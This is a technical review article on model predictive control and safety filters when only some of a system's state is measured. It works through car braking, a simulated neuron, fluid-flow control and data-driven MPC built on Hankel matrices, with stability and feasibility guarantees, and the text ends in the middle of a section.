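# Model predictive control from partial observations, and safety filters around learned policies

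## What are model predictive control, safety filters and partial observation?

Model predictive control (MPC) steers a system using a model that forecasts its behavior. At each step, a computer makes a short plan, carries out only the first action, measures again and makes a new plan. Engineers also call it receding-horizon control because the period the plan covers moves forward with time. The idea dates from 1963. It had little effect until the 1970s, when chemical plants adopted it because their processes were slow enough for the computers of the time (Grüne, 2013, *Nominal Model Predictive Control*).

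A safety filter uses much the same methods for a different purpose. It sits between a system and whatever controls it, which may be a person, an ordinary controller or a neural network, and lets each proposed action through unless it would put the system on course for failure. Advanced emergency braking is a related technology. According to the German Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, it warns the driver of a likely collision and then brakes independently. The EU has required it on certain heavy goods vehicles and buses since November 2018.

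Both methods depend on knowing what condition the system is in, and sensors rarely report all of it. Control theorists call this partial observation.

### The system and its limits

Suppose that time runs in steps, k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Two equations describe the system:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

y(k) = h(x(k))

Here x(k) is the state, which is everything about the system that, together with future inputs, determines how it will evolve. The input u(k) is what the controller can set. The disturbance w(k) stands for whatever the model leaves out. *The Safety Filter*, a review by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), includes wind, motor wear and modelling error in this term. The observation or output y(k) is what the sensors report. Real sensors are noisy, so the review lets the disturbance enter h as well. Any part of the state that the controller or filter does not measure is hidden.

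A car driving towards a wall makes a convenient example. Its state consists of the distance s to the wall and the speed v. The input is the acceleration a, and the brakes can deliver at most b = 5 m/s² of deceleration. The car measures its position, and so its distance to the wall, but not its speed. With steps of a tenth of a second and no disturbance, its equations are

s(k+1) = s(k) − 0.1 v(k) − 0.005 a(k)

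v(k+1) = v(k) + 0.1 a(k)

Designers specify what must not happen as a set of states. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call this the failure set, and they call all the other states, where the system has to remain, the constraint set. For the car, the failure set is s < 0, which means the car has run into the wall.

A car can be outside the failure set and still be unsafe. From 10 m/s it needs v²/2b = 100/10 = 10 m to stop, so if it is 9 m from the wall, it will hit the wall at a little over 3 m/s even if it brakes as hard as it can. The safe states are therefore those with s ≥ v²/2b. Once the car is in this set, braking keeps it there, a property that control theorists call controlled invariance. Some invariant set is usually easy to find (a parked car is safe forever), but Hsu and colleagues point out that it is difficult to find one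 large enough to be useful.

### One cycle of model predictive control

At step k, the controller uses the model to predict the states x̂(1), …, x̂(N) that would follow from the current state under a sequence of inputs û(0), …, û(N−1). It chooses the sequence that minimizes the objective function while satisfying all the constraints. It applies û(0), discards the rest, and starts again at step k+1 from the new state.

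The number N is the horizon, and it fixes how much of the future enters the cost:

J = ℓ(x̂(0), û(0)) + … + ℓ(x̂(N−1), û(N−1))

where ℓ is the price of a single step, for instance the distance from a target plus the effort spent. Designers often add a price for the last predicted state.

A plan can meet its constraints over a finite horizon and still lead to a crash just after the horizon ends. Suppose the car plans one second ahead and is required only to stay clear of the wall during that second. At 10 m/s and 8.5 m from the wall, such a plan exists, because the car travels only 7.5 m during a second of full braking. The plan ends with the car 1 m from the wall and still moving at 5 m/s. Three steps later, the planning problem has no solution even if the car has braked fully all along, and the crash was unavoidable from the start.

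The usual cure is a terminal set Ω, a set of safe states in which every plan has to end and in which a known policy can keep the system for good:

x̂(N) ∈ Ω, where every x in Ω has an admissible input u with f(x, u, 0) ∈ Ω

For the car, Ω can be the set of states where it is standing still in front of the wall, and the known policy can be to keep the brakes on. At 10 m/s the car needs two seconds to brake, so a three-second horizon leaves about one second in which it can act freely before braking.

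With such a set in place, a solution now implies a solution at every later step. This is recursive feasibility. If S is the set of states from which an admissible plan exists, the condition reads

x ∈ S ⟹ f(x, û(0), 0) ∈ S

The proof, which recurs throughout the subject, starts with the plan from the last step. We drop the input that the controller has just applied and append one that keeps the system inside Ω. The shifted plan meets every limit, so at least one solution exists, although the controller may find a better one. Recursive feasibility does not ensure that the system settles at its target. Berberich and Allgöwer (2024), in *An Overview of Systems-Theoretic Guarantees in Data-Driven Model Predictive Control*, warn that the basic cycle can leave the controlled system unstable. They suggest either a sufficiently long horizon or terminal ingredients, such as a terminal set with a suitable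 terminal cost.

The shifting argument also assumes that the system ends up where the model predicted. When it does not, the old plan starts from the wrong place. Constraint tightening makes room for this by planning against stricter limits than the real ones. If E(j) contains every forecast error that could have built up after j steps, and X is the constraint set, the plan has to satisfy

x̂(j) + e ∈ X for every e in E(j)

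A car whose predicted position may be off by half a metre should plan to stop at least half a metre short of the wall and hold back some braking power to correct deviations along the way. If it plans to brake at 4.5 m/s² instead of 5 m/s², its planned stopping distance grows from 10 m to 11.1 m. It is much harder to determine how large E(j) has to be when the model comes from data, or when the starting state is itself an estimate.

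### What the observations reveal

Every formula above requires the current state. Grüne lists this requirement among the drawbacks of MPC because, when the sensors measure only outputs, the controller needs an observer, an algorithm that estimates the state from past inputs and observations. Whether an observer can succeed depends on how the hidden part of the state behaves.

The car's speed is an easy case, because two successive distances and the acceleration applied between them determine it exactly. In the standard textbook, *Model Predictive Control*, Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017) call a system observable if some input makes any two distinct states distinguishable by their outputs within a finite time. A linear system x(k+1) = Ax(k), y(k) = Cx(k) with n state variables is observable if the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. For the car, the rows of this matrix are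 (1, 0) and (1, −0.1), which are independent, so the car is observable.

An observable system can still have an inaccurate state estimate. If each position reading may be wrong by 5 cm, the speed computed from two readings a tenth of a second apart may be wrong by 1 m/s. A car that could be doing 11 m/s has to allow 12.1 m for stopping. Longer records reduce the error but take time to collect. The words "some input" matter because a nonlinear system, unlike a linear one, may reveal different information under different inputs. For example, if brake strength is a hidden state, the position readings reveal it only once the car brakes.

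Other hidden quantities leave no trace in the observations. If the brake discs are still warm from an earlier stop but their temperature doesn't affect the car's motion, position readings carry no information about this heat. If a tenth of the excess heat disappears at each step, an observer can still start from any guess and run the model, and after 44 steps less than 1% of its initial error remains. But if the hidden quantity is instead the excess temperature of a faulty battery cell, which grows by a tenth at each step, the same procedure multiplies the initial error by 66 over 44 steps, and more position data will not help.

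The warm discs and the battery cell differ in detectability. *Reciprocal relationship between detectability and observability in a non-uniform setting* (2025) restates the classical formulation, which requires all unobservable components of a system to be asymptotically stable, so that whatever the observations never reveal dies out by itself. Components that merely do not grow fail this requirement. Rawlings and colleagues give the example of a state that never changes and never shows in the output, so the best estimate is always the initial guess, which is right only by luck. For nonlinear systems the condition compares pairs of trajectories, and *Robust output feedback model predictive control using online estimation bounds* (2021) derives observers and error bounds from it.

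Detectability concerns the long run, but a car 10 m from the wall has two seconds. An estimation error that will eventually vanish can still be too large when the car has to brake.

### What a safety filter does

A safety filter wraps a task policy, a controller or agent that proposes actions and need not be safe. The filter has three parts. The fallback policy is a last resort for keeping the system safe. The monitor checks a proposed action and returns a number Δ, which is non-negative only if the fallback could still keep the system safe after that action. The intervention rule determines what happens when a proposed action fails the check.

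The car's fallback is braking, so the monitor computes whether the car could still stop after one more step. Say the car is 11.2 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s. If the proposal is to coast for a step, the car would have 10.2 m left and need 10 m to stop, so the monitor passes it. If the proposal is to accelerate at 2 m/s², the car would have 10.19 m left and need 10.4 m to stop, so the filter brakes instead.

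Such a switch interferes as late as possible. However, Wang and colleagues note that it can cause chatter, a rapid alternation between the task policy and the fallback, when the task policy keeps proposing inputs that move the system towards the edge of the safe set. Other filters compute the safe input nearest to the proposed one, which gives smoother corrections. The predictive safety filter does this by solving an MPC problem to find a safe plan whose first input is close to the proposed one.

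Hsu and colleagues prove a general theorem for such filters. Suppose the fallback passes the monitor's check at the start, and the filter never lets a failing action through when the fallback would pass. Then the system stays out of the failure set for every task policy. The filter might never use the fallback, since it only has to keep it available. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, state a premise that the theorem leaves implicit, which is that an action that passes the check must lead to a situation in which the fallback also passes. This is the filter's counterpart to recursive feasibility, and a monitor with a short horizon or a poor state estimate can violate it.

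The theorem also covers hidden states if the monitor works with an information state, a summary of everything the filter has learned so far, instead of the state itself. In the worst-case version, this is the set of all states consistent with the record, and an action passes only if the fallback is safe from each of them. The car, for example, has to brake for the highest speed its readings allow. Hsu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a robot in an unmapped building. The robot's own motion is known exactly, but the filter treats all unexplored space as a possible obstacle and rejects any action after which the robot could no longer stop within the space it has already seen to be free.

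A controller and a filter may thus solve nearly the same optimisation problem with different aims. A controller is designed to bring the system to a target while keeping a cost function low, whereas a filter has no task of its own. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares filters by the set of states in which each leaves the proposed input unchanged. The larger this set, the less the filter interferes while keeping its safety guarantee. This criterion does not require the system to reach a target, so a filter could let a car circle a car park indefinitely. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) observe that predictive safety filters lack the intrinsic stability properties of classical MPC. Small errors in the design assumptions can also leave the filter's planning problem without a solution when the system most needs a safe input.

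### How strong a guarantee can be

The word "safe" covers claims of very different strength. A worst-case guarantee for all time says that

x(k) ∉ F for all k ≥ 0 and for every disturbance sequence within stated bounds

where F is the failure set. A probabilistic guarantee allows a small chance δ of failure:

P(x(k) ∉ F for all k ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Some authors impose the probability on each step separately, or only over a finite period. This choice matters because a system with an independent 0.1% risk of failure at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps without one. Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner but worry about using them for driving, where rare events can do most of the harm.

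Both kinds hold only within the operational design domain, the conditions for which the designers built the system. Outside it, a filter keeps running, but nothing has been proved about it and the only evidence is empirical. Borquez and Fisac tested a filter in both situations using simulated races. They wrapped a learned racing policy in a filter built for a friction coefficient of 1.05 and ran 60 laps per method on unfamiliar tracks. Without a filter, the policy crashed in 45 laps, while none of the three filtered versions crashed, consistent with the proof. The researchers then lowered the friction to 0.6 without adjusting the filter. With a permissive setting, the car crashed in 10 of 60 laps. It completed all 60 with a cautious setting, and also with one that became more cautious whenever the policy received unfamiliar input.

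Those last results are encouraging, but no theorem supports them. Even if the laps were independent samples of the same conditions, 60 laps without a crash would be compatible with a true crash rate of nearly 5%. Many learned filters lack a theorem from the start. Hsu and colleagues caution that a neural network trained to score the safety of actions comes with no guarantee on its own.

Engineers are nonetheless extending the scheme well beyond cars. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) defines a filter for generative AI agents with the same monitor, fallback and intervention rule. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, lists what a filter needs besides a correct optimisation: fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, feasible corrective actions, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. MPC theory addresses several of these needs, but for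 a controller that chooses every input itself to minimise a known cost. A filter leaves that choice to a policy its designers may know almost nothing about. Do the results proved for the controller also hold for the filter when the model comes from data and part of the state is hidden?

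## Can a controller learn to forecast a system from one measured variable?

A controller that has to hold one measured quantity near a target needs to forecast only that quantity, not the whole state. Hidden variables matter only through their effect on the forecast, which a model may be able to learn from past measurements without identifying the variables themselves. In *Nonlinear model predictive control of a conductance-based neuron model via data-driven forecasting*, Fehrman and Meliza (2024) tried this on a simulated nerve cell, using a controller that received only the voltage across the cell's membrane.

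### A neuron with hidden channels

The simulated cell follows the Connor-Stevens model, a set of equations for a spiking neuron. The membrane stores charge like a capacitor with capacitance C, so the total current through it determines how fast its voltage V changes:

C dV/dt = I_Na + I_K + I_A + I_leak + I_noise + I_inj

The first three terms are the sodium, potassium and "A-type" currents, which flow through channels that open and close as the voltage changes. Five hidden variables, called gates, describe how open these channels are. The controller sets only I_inj, the current that an electrode injects. I_noise simulates random signals from two other neurons, one exciting the cell and one inhibiting it, each firing about 20 times a second. The researchers scaled I_noise to give a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 relative to the injected current.

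They simulated two types of neuron. As the injected current rises past a threshold, the firing rate of a Type I neuron climbs smoothly from zero, while that of a Type II neuron jumps. To get Type II, they removed the A-type current and changed one parameter of the leak current. The two A-type gates then no longer affect the voltage. Like the brake disc heat in the earlier example, the gates are unobservable but harmless, since each settles towards a value set by the voltage.

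The present voltage alone is not enough for a forecast. At −40 mV, the voltage may be rising into a spike, with sodium channels opening that will push it higher, or falling from one, with open potassium channels pulling it lower. A controller can distinguish the two cases by comparing the present reading with the previous one.

### Why past voltages can stand in for hidden variables

Using a window of past measurements in place of the state is known as delay embedding. With M measurements, the window is

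S(k) = (y(k), y(k−1), …, y(k−M+1))

Suppose that the system has no input and that no two states produce the same window. The window then determines the state, and the state determines the next measurement, so there must be a function G with

y(k+1) = G(S(k))

An engineer can fit G to recorded data without knowing what the hidden variables are, or even how many there are.

Takens' theorem (1981) gives a condition under which different states produce different windows. *Generalized synchronization in the presence of dynamical noise and its detection* (2025) states it as M ≥ 2d + 1, where d is the dimension of the state space. A curve, for which d = 1, illustrates the factor of 2. If a curve drawn on a flat sheet crosses itself, a small nudge only moves the crossing, but in three dimensions a small nudge removes it. Similarly, a d-dimensional surface needs more than 2d dimensions before a small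 nudge can remove its crossings. At a crossing, two states share a window, so G has no single correct value.

Takens' theorem holds for "generic" systems and measurements, which means almost all of them, but it may not hold for a particular system. The car with warm brake discs, observed only through its position, is one exception. *Chaos as an Intermittently Forced Linear System* (2016) notes that other researchers have linked the theorem to nonlinear observability, which also concerns whether measurements determine a system's state.

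Inputs make the condition more demanding. Stark extended the theorem to a system driven by a second, deterministic system, and the window then has to cover the dimensions of both:

M ≥ 2(d_driver + d_system) + 1

The neuron has six state variables (the voltage and five gates). Fehrman and Meliza drove it during training with a current generated by three equations, so this formula requires 19 voltage readings, but they used two. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and *Measure-Theoretic Time-Delay Embedding* (2024) argues that the number of readings should ideally depend on the dimension of the attractor, the set on which the trajectories settle, which can be much smaller than the full state space. But even a one-dimensional attractor would require three readings, so the theorem does not explain why two were enough here. The theorem also assumes that the system generating the current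 runs independently of the neuron, whereas a feedback controller chooses its current in response to the neuron. Stark and colleagues treated random forcing in a separate paper in 2003.

Noise causes a different problem. Takens' theorem guarantees that windows of measurements preserve the topology of the attractor but not its geometry, so two very different states may have distinct but almost identical windows. *A First Analysis of the Stability of Takens' Embedding* (2014) warns that small imperfections can therefore have arbitrarily large effects, and notes that practitioners usually take more delays than the theorem requires. Computing the car's speed from two positions was a mild case of this problem. In the neuron simulation, the voltage readings are exact and noise enters only through the synaptic current. Recordings from an electrode inside a real cell come close to this, but most other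 ways of recording neurons do not.

### The forecasting model

Fehrman and Meliza forecast the next voltage with the equation

V(n+1) = V(n) + F(S(n)) + α(I(n+1) + I(n))

It comes from adding up the currents over one time step, Δt = 0.1 ms. The new voltage is the old one plus the charge that has crossed the membrane, divided by C. The last term is the part due to the injected current I. The experimenter knows this current, so its average over the step is easy to approximate from its values at the two ends, which gives α = Δt/2C. The model cell has a capacitance of 1 µF, so a steady 100 µA raises its voltage by 10 mV per step if nothing opposes it. (These currents are enormous by biological standards because the model cell has a surface of 1 cm².)

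F has to supply the rest, which is the effect of all the channels and the leak. Its input is the window S(n) = (V(n), V(n−1)). The researchers chose the window's length with a standard algorithm that compares how well windows of different lengths predict, which gave two readings for both types of neuron. F is a radial basis function network, a weighted sum of 50 bell-shaped functions centred on typical pairs of voltages. A regularised least-squares fit finds the 50 weights and α in one calculation. Clark and colleagues had already used this kind of model in 2022 to forecast recordings from real neurons, though with at least five times as many samples per second.

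The researchers fitted a separate model for each neuron type to five seconds of simulated data. They injected a chaotic current, taken from one variable of the Lorenz equations, to make the neuron visit many states. With the usual parameters, this variable stays within about ±20. They multiplied it by 1.8 for Type I and 0.5 for Type II, which gives currents within roughly ±36 µA and ±10 µA.

The controller could later use up to 100 µA. The injected current has its own linear term, so the model can extrapolate its direct effect, but it cannot extrapolate F in the same way. A bump shrinks to about a ten-thousandth of its height 30 mV from its centre. For a pair of voltages far from all the training data, F is therefore close to zero, and the model forecasts the voltage as if the membrane had no channels. The window also leaves out past currents, so F has the same value for a rise from V(n−1)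 to V(n) whether sodium channels or the electrode caused it, even though the two cases can lead to different voltages at the next step.

To test the forecasts, the researchers gave the model two initial voltages and a new chaotic current, then let it run without correction. It missed some spikes. They also ran the simulated neuron several times with the same current but fresh noise, and the model's errors were about as large as the differences between those runs. The noise therefore explains much of the error, at least for currents like those in the training data.

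### How well the controller tracked its targets

At every step, the controller measured the voltage and planned five steps ahead, or half a millisecond, which is shorter than a typical spike. It minimised the squared distance from a reference voltage plus a penalty on abrupt changes in current. Fehrman and Meliza's 2023 preprint lists the weights, which differ between the two neuron types. In two of the three experiments, the Type II controller had no separate penalty on the last predicted voltage.

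In the first experiment, MPC had to make each neuron reproduce 50 of its own earlier one-second recordings. For comparison, the researchers replayed the current that had produced each recording. Replay would have worked perfectly in a noiseless neuron, but here the noise was different each time. MPC matched the original spike times much better than replay did for both neuron types. For Type II, MPC's mean squared voltage error was only slightly lower than replay's, perhaps because even a small delay in a spike greatly increases this error.

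The second experiment was harder because each neuron type had to follow recordings from the other. Replaying the original current often failed to make Type I neurons fire at all and tended to make Type II neurons fire too often. MPC did better on every measure and made each type follow the other's voltage.

In the third experiment, the researchers specified only when the neuron should spike. MPC timed the spikes well, but a proportional controller, which multiplies the voltage error at each moment by a fixed number, did much better. Even preset 2 ms pulses of current produced almost the desired spikes. Fehrman and Meliza expected this result, since electrophysiologists have long controlled single cells with simple feedback. They recommend MPC for systems with many dimensions and many constraints.

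Because of this comparison, the good tracking is only limited evidence that the forecasts are accurate. If a controller with no model can follow the target, then strong inputs and a new measurement every 0.1 ms can make up for large forecast errors. The study does show that a model fitted only to voltage and current, with no equations for the channels, can be used for control in simulation.

The study does not establish any of the guarantees from the previous section. The controller's only hard limit is on the injected current, so injecting nothing is always feasible and recursive feasibility is trivial. If the voltage also had to stay below some level, the controller would need a terminal set and a bound on the forecast error, and the study provides neither. A forecast that misses a spike can be wrong by about 100 mV, nearly the neuron's whole range, and tightening the constraints by that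 much would leave no room to plan. Limits on the gates would be even harder to enforce, because the model contains no gates. If too high a level of some hidden quantity harmed the cell, the controller could drive the cell to that level while tracking the voltage perfectly.

### From one cell to a network

In *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold*, Fehrman and Meliza (2025) controlled a simulated network of about 600 spiking neurons that they had trained to classify handwritten digits. The controller received spikes from 20% of the neurons. Neural networks compressed these spikes into two numbers, a linear model forecast those numbers, and MPC chose the images to show the spiking network. Both MPC and a tuned feedback controller without a model reached their targets, usually within 20 to 50 steps. When the researchers kept the settings but sampled new sets of neurons, MPC tracked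 better than the feedback controller at every fraction of neurons observed except 1%, where the forecasting model was poor. Apart from the short smoothing of the spikes, the model used no past measurements, and the researchers suggest that delay embedding might help when few neurons are observable.

Neither study used living cells. With real neurons, the computer would have to solve each planning problem within a fraction of a millisecond, whereas a simulation can pause. Other groups have completed parts of the task. *Quantitative prediction of intracellular dynamics and synaptic currents* reports models of a real neural circuit that researchers can fit during an experiment, with closed-loop control as a next step. *In vivo efficacy of current stimuli computed by optimal tracking* describes stimuli that researchers computed with optimal control and tested in living neurons.

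### An explicit estimate instead of a window

For networks, Fehrman and Meliza expect that noisier measurements may call for a state estimator. Marra, Semeraro and colleagues (2025) built a controller that uses one in *Latent-Space Non-Linear Model Predictive Control for Partially-Observable Systems*. They aim to control fluid flow, but they tested the controller on simulations of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard test case that shares some features with the equations of fluid motion.

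In the one-dimensional version, the state consists of 64 values along a line. Marra and colleagues first recorded 10,000 complete snapshots and extracted the 14 patterns that accounted for 99.99% of the variance. The 14 amplitudes of these patterns form a compressed state q. They then fitted a polynomial model for its next value:

q(k+1) = c + Aq + (quadratic and cubic terms in q) + Bu + (products of q and u)

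When the starting state was known, the average forecast error stayed below 10% for 10 time units. The controller planned only 2 time units (20 steps) ahead.

During control, it received noisy readings from a few sensors, often four. An unscented Kalman filter, which is a type of observer, turned these into an estimate of q. At each step it runs the model forward to get a prediction q̂⁻ and the sensor readings ŷ that this prediction implies. It then corrects the prediction using the actual readings y:

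q̂⁺ = q̂⁻ + K(y − ŷ)

The matrix K sets how much weight the filter gives the sensors relative to the model. To calculate K, the filter runs a set of test points through the nonlinear model (65 points when there are four sensors) and measures how they spread. Starting from a rough guess, the filter reduced its error to below 10% within 5 time units.

The controller had to hold the system at each of three unstable equilibria, using four actuators. With four sensors and low noise, it brought all 100 runs to the target in each case. Small errors remained near one equilibrium, which the researchers attribute to the learned model rather than the state estimates. Results worsened with fewer sensors, more noise or less frequent readings.

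The two-dimensional version had 16 actuators and 1,024 grid values, which the researchers compressed to 60. The estimation error stayed below about 5% in every test, with grids of 9 to 25 sensors. Control was less accurate. Even when the controller received the true compressed state, its average distance from the target levelled off at around 19%. Better sensors cannot remove that error, which must come from the model, the actuators or the way the controller weighs its goals.

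The two approaches need different data. Marra and colleagues had to record the full state during training, but not afterwards, whereas the neuron model never used gate measurements. If nobody can measure the hidden variables even in the laboratory, a window of past readings may be the only practical choice. A window also needs no initial guess, and a bad reading drops out once the window moves past it.

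A short window also discards information. The neuron's two voltage readings span 0.1 ms, while the random synaptic current fades over about 10 ms, so older readings contain information about the current that the model never uses. A longer window would recover some of it, but F would then have more inputs and need more data. A Kalman filter retains information from earlier readings in its estimate, averages out noise over many readings and can run on its model alone when a reading is missing. However, if that model is wrong, it can make the estimate less accurate.

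The filter also calculates how uncertain its estimate is. This uncertainty resembles the error set E(j) that constraint tightening needs, but it depends on Gaussian assumptions and on noise levels for the model that Marra and colleagues set by hand. Their controller plans from the best estimate and ignores the uncertainty. Its hard limits, like those in the neuron study, apply only to the inputs.

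Combining a good estimator with a good controller does not guarantee stability. For linear systems without constraints, engineers can design the two separately, a result known as the separation principle. Marra and colleagues acknowledge that this principle generally fails for nonlinear systems. They rely on MPC's ability to tolerate small estimation errors, and leave robust versions that quantify these errors to future work. Stability has been proved for some controllers that plan directly from recorded inputs and outputs, mostly for linear systems. These proofs require a window that contains past inputs as well as measurements.

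## What can be proved when the controller has only input and output data?

For a linear system, a short window of past inputs and outputs can replace the state completely. Take a cart whose position p changes by its speed v at each step, and whose speed changes by the push u:

p(k+1) = p(k) + v(k)

v(k+1) = v(k) + u(k)

A sensor reports only the position, so y(k) = p(k). The difference between two successive readings is the speed, and substituting it into the equations gives

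y(k+2) = 2y(k+1) − y(k) + u(k)

The speed no longer appears. Two readings and one past push determine the next reading. Unlike the neuron model's window, this one includes a past input. Without that input, the forecast would be wrong by exactly the size of the push.

In 2005, Willems and colleagues proved that a sufficiently varied recording of inputs and outputs can serve as the model, so an engineer does not have to estimate the three coefficients from the data. Their result is now known as the Fundamental Lemma.

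### One recording in place of a model

Suppose the cart starts at rest at position 0, and an experimenter records nine steps with a single push of 1 at step 4. The positions are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. Cutting this record into overlapping windows of three steps gives seven columns:

| Window starts at step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First push | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
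| Second push | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third push | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Third position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The top half is the Hankel matrix H₃(u) and the bottom half is H₃(y). In a Hankel matrix, each row repeats the row above it, shifted by one step.

Later, the cart passes through positions 4 and 7, and it receives a push of −1 at position 4. We forecast its next position by taking 4 times the last column and subtracting the columns for steps 5 and 4. The result matches both positions and the push, and its last entry is the forecast, 12 − 2 − 1 = 9. The equation gives the same answer, 14 − 4 − 1 = 9, but the calculation with columns does not use it.

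In general, let the system have n state variables and m inputs. If the recorded inputs are varied enough, then a sequence of L inputs ū and outputs ȳ is a possible trajectory of the system if and only if some list of weights α satisfies

H_L(u) α = ū and H_L(y) α = ȳ

One direction follows from linearity, because sums and multiples of trajectories are also trajectories. The other follows from counting dimensions. The starting state (n numbers) and the inputs (mL numbers) determine a trajectory, so the possible trajectories form a space of dimension mL + n. For the cart, this dimension is 3 + 2 = 5, and five of the seven columns are independent.

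The inputs are "varied enough" if they are persistently exciting of order L + n, which means that the rows of H_{L+n}(u) are linearly independent. The single push meets this condition for L = 3. A constant push fails because every window contains the same inputs, and no weighted sum of those windows can represent a plan in which the push changes. The lemma also requires a controllable system, in which the inputs can steer every part of the state.

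### Planning with exact data

Berberich, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Stability and Robustness Guarantees*, turned the lemma into a controller. At each step it chooses weights α, inputs û and outputs ŷ that minimise

J = Σ ‖û(j) − u_s‖²_R + ‖ŷ(j) − y_s‖²_Q, summed over j = 0, …, N−1

where u_s and y_s are the target input and output, and the matrices R and Q set the price of deviating from them. The plan has to meet four conditions:

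- H_{N+n}(u) α = û and H_{N+n}(y) α = ŷ, so that the plan is a possible trajectory.
- For j = −n, …, −1, û(j) and ŷ(j) equal the last n measured pairs, so that the plan starts from the present state.
- For j = N−n, …, N−1, û(j) = u_s and ŷ(j) = y_s, so that the plan ends at rest at the target.
- For j = 0, …, N−1, û(j) and ŷ(j) stay within their limits U and Y.

The third condition is a terminal set containing a single point. If the inputs and outputs stay at the target for n steps, the hidden state must also be at its resting value. For the cart, two equal positions and no push imply zero speed.

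The theorem for exact data assumes persistent excitation of order N + 2n, a horizon N of at least n, and a mild condition on the cost, which holds when the limits are described by linear inequalities. If the planning problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step, the inputs and outputs always stay within their limits, and the system converges exponentially to the target. MPC with a perfect model would provide the same guarantees.

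Recursive feasibility follows from the usual shifted plan. Stability needs a further argument, because the cost contains only inputs and outputs and does not penalise a hidden state directly. Berberich and colleagues use detectability to fill this gap. With the target at zero, it guarantees a quadratic function W of the state such that

W(x(k+1)) − W(x(k)) ≤ −½‖x(k)‖² + c₁‖u(k)‖² + c₂‖y(k)‖²

The optimal cost J* falls at each step by the stage cost of that step's input and output. For a small enough γ, this decrease outweighs the two positive terms, so J* + γW falls by at least ½γ‖x(k)‖² at every step. The hidden state therefore converges as well.

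The planner needs little data. With a horizon of 10 steps, the recording of the cart must be at least 27 steps long. The planner then has 16 unknowns, compared with 10 for a planner that has a model and measures the state.

The terminal condition is more restrictive, since the controller works only from states that can reach the target within N steps. The target must also be a true equilibrium, which is hard to check without a model. Berberich and Allgöwer describe a version that avoids both problems by letting the optimiser choose an intermediate equilibrium and penalising its distance from the target. *Robust stability analysis of a simple data-driven model predictive control approach* (Bongard, Berberich and colleagues, 2021) drops the terminal condition and proves stability for a sufficiently long horizon. The required horizon grows with the set of starting states to be covered.

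### What remains when the data are noisy

Suppose the third position in the cart's recording reads 0.01 instead of 0. The first column of the table is then zero except for its last entry, 0.01. Adding −500 times this column to the earlier sum changes neither the known positions nor the pushes, but it moves the forecast from 9 to 4. Large enough weights can produce any forecast from the noisy recording, and a planner that minimises an objective will choose a forecast that looks better than what the cart will actually do.

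Berberich and colleagues therefore penalise large weights. They also add a slack variable σ, which lets the plan deviate slightly from the recorded data. If no measurement error exceeds ε̄, the planner minimises

J + λ_α ε̄ ‖α‖² + λ_σ ‖σ‖², with H_{N+n}(ỹ) α = ŷ + σ

where ỹ is the noisy record and the λs are tuning weights. The proof also requires a horizon of at least 2n, a bound on σ, and a controller that applies n inputs before it plans again. Bongard and colleagues later removed the last two requirements for long horizons.

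The guarantee is weaker than before. If the noise is low enough, the data informative enough relative to the noise, and the tuning weights suitable, then

‖x(t) − x_s‖² ≤ cᵗ ‖x(0) − x_s‖² + β(ε̄)

for some c < 1. The last term grows with the noise and vanishes without it, so the system converges to a neighbourhood of the target. The set of starting states that the theorem covers shrinks as the noise grows. Stronger excitation during the recording enlarges it again.

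*Stability in data-driven MPC* (Berberich, Köhler and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler explanation of why any guarantee still holds when the data are noisy. It shows that bounded noise changes the planned inputs by a bounded amount. Noisy data therefore act like a small disturbance to the inputs chosen by an ordinary model-based controller, which many such controllers tolerate.

It is difficult to calculate how low the noise has to be. The 2019 paper calls its theorem qualitative for this reason, and an engineer with a given recording usually cannot confirm that the theorem applies. The paper supports the theorem with a simulation of four connected water tanks, only two of which have sensors. Using 400 recorded steps with errors of up to 0.002, the controller reached its target with slight deviations. With the same settings but no terminal condition, the system diverged.

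The richness of the inputs is the only assumption behind the proof that is easy to check from the recording. With exact data, the engineer could also calculate the number of state variables from the rank of the table (5 − 3 = 2 for the cart), but noise raises the rank, so they have to supply an upper bound instead. In the tank simulation, assuming ten state variables instead of the true four did no harm, but assuming fewer than four could make the system unstable. The noise bound and the assumption that the system is linear also have to come from prior knowledge.

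### Keeping measured outputs within limits

The 2019 theorem for noisy data limits only the inputs. To limit the outputs as well, the controller needs constraint tightening, and so a bound on the forecast error. Berberich and colleagues had already derived one. The error j steps ahead is at most

ε̄‖α‖₁ + ‖σ(j)‖ + ρ(j) · (ε̄(‖α‖₁ + 1) + ‖σ_past‖)

where σ_past is the slack over the initial window and ρ(j) describes how strongly an error in that window affects the output j steps later. This bound does the job of the error set E(j), except that it depends on the plan through α and σ, so a plan that needs large weights also needs wide margins.

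*Robust Constraint Satisfaction in Data-Driven MPC* (2020) uses such a tightening to prove recursive feasibility and keep the true outputs within their limits despite noisy measurements. It also shows how to estimate the two system constants the tightening requires. *A novel constraint tightening approach for robust data-driven predictive control* (2022) extends these guarantees to disturbances that act on the system itself, including when the controller measures only outputs.

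The margins can become wide, because errors in the position readings also distort the speed estimated from them. For the cart, reading errors of up to 1 cm can add 20 cm of forecast error over ten steps. Berberich and Allgöwer note that a stabilising feedback underneath the planner can narrow the margins.

### Nonlinear systems

None of this applies directly to the neuron or any other nonlinear system, because the sum of two trajectories is generally not a trajectory. Berberich and Allgöwer describe two ways to work around this problem.

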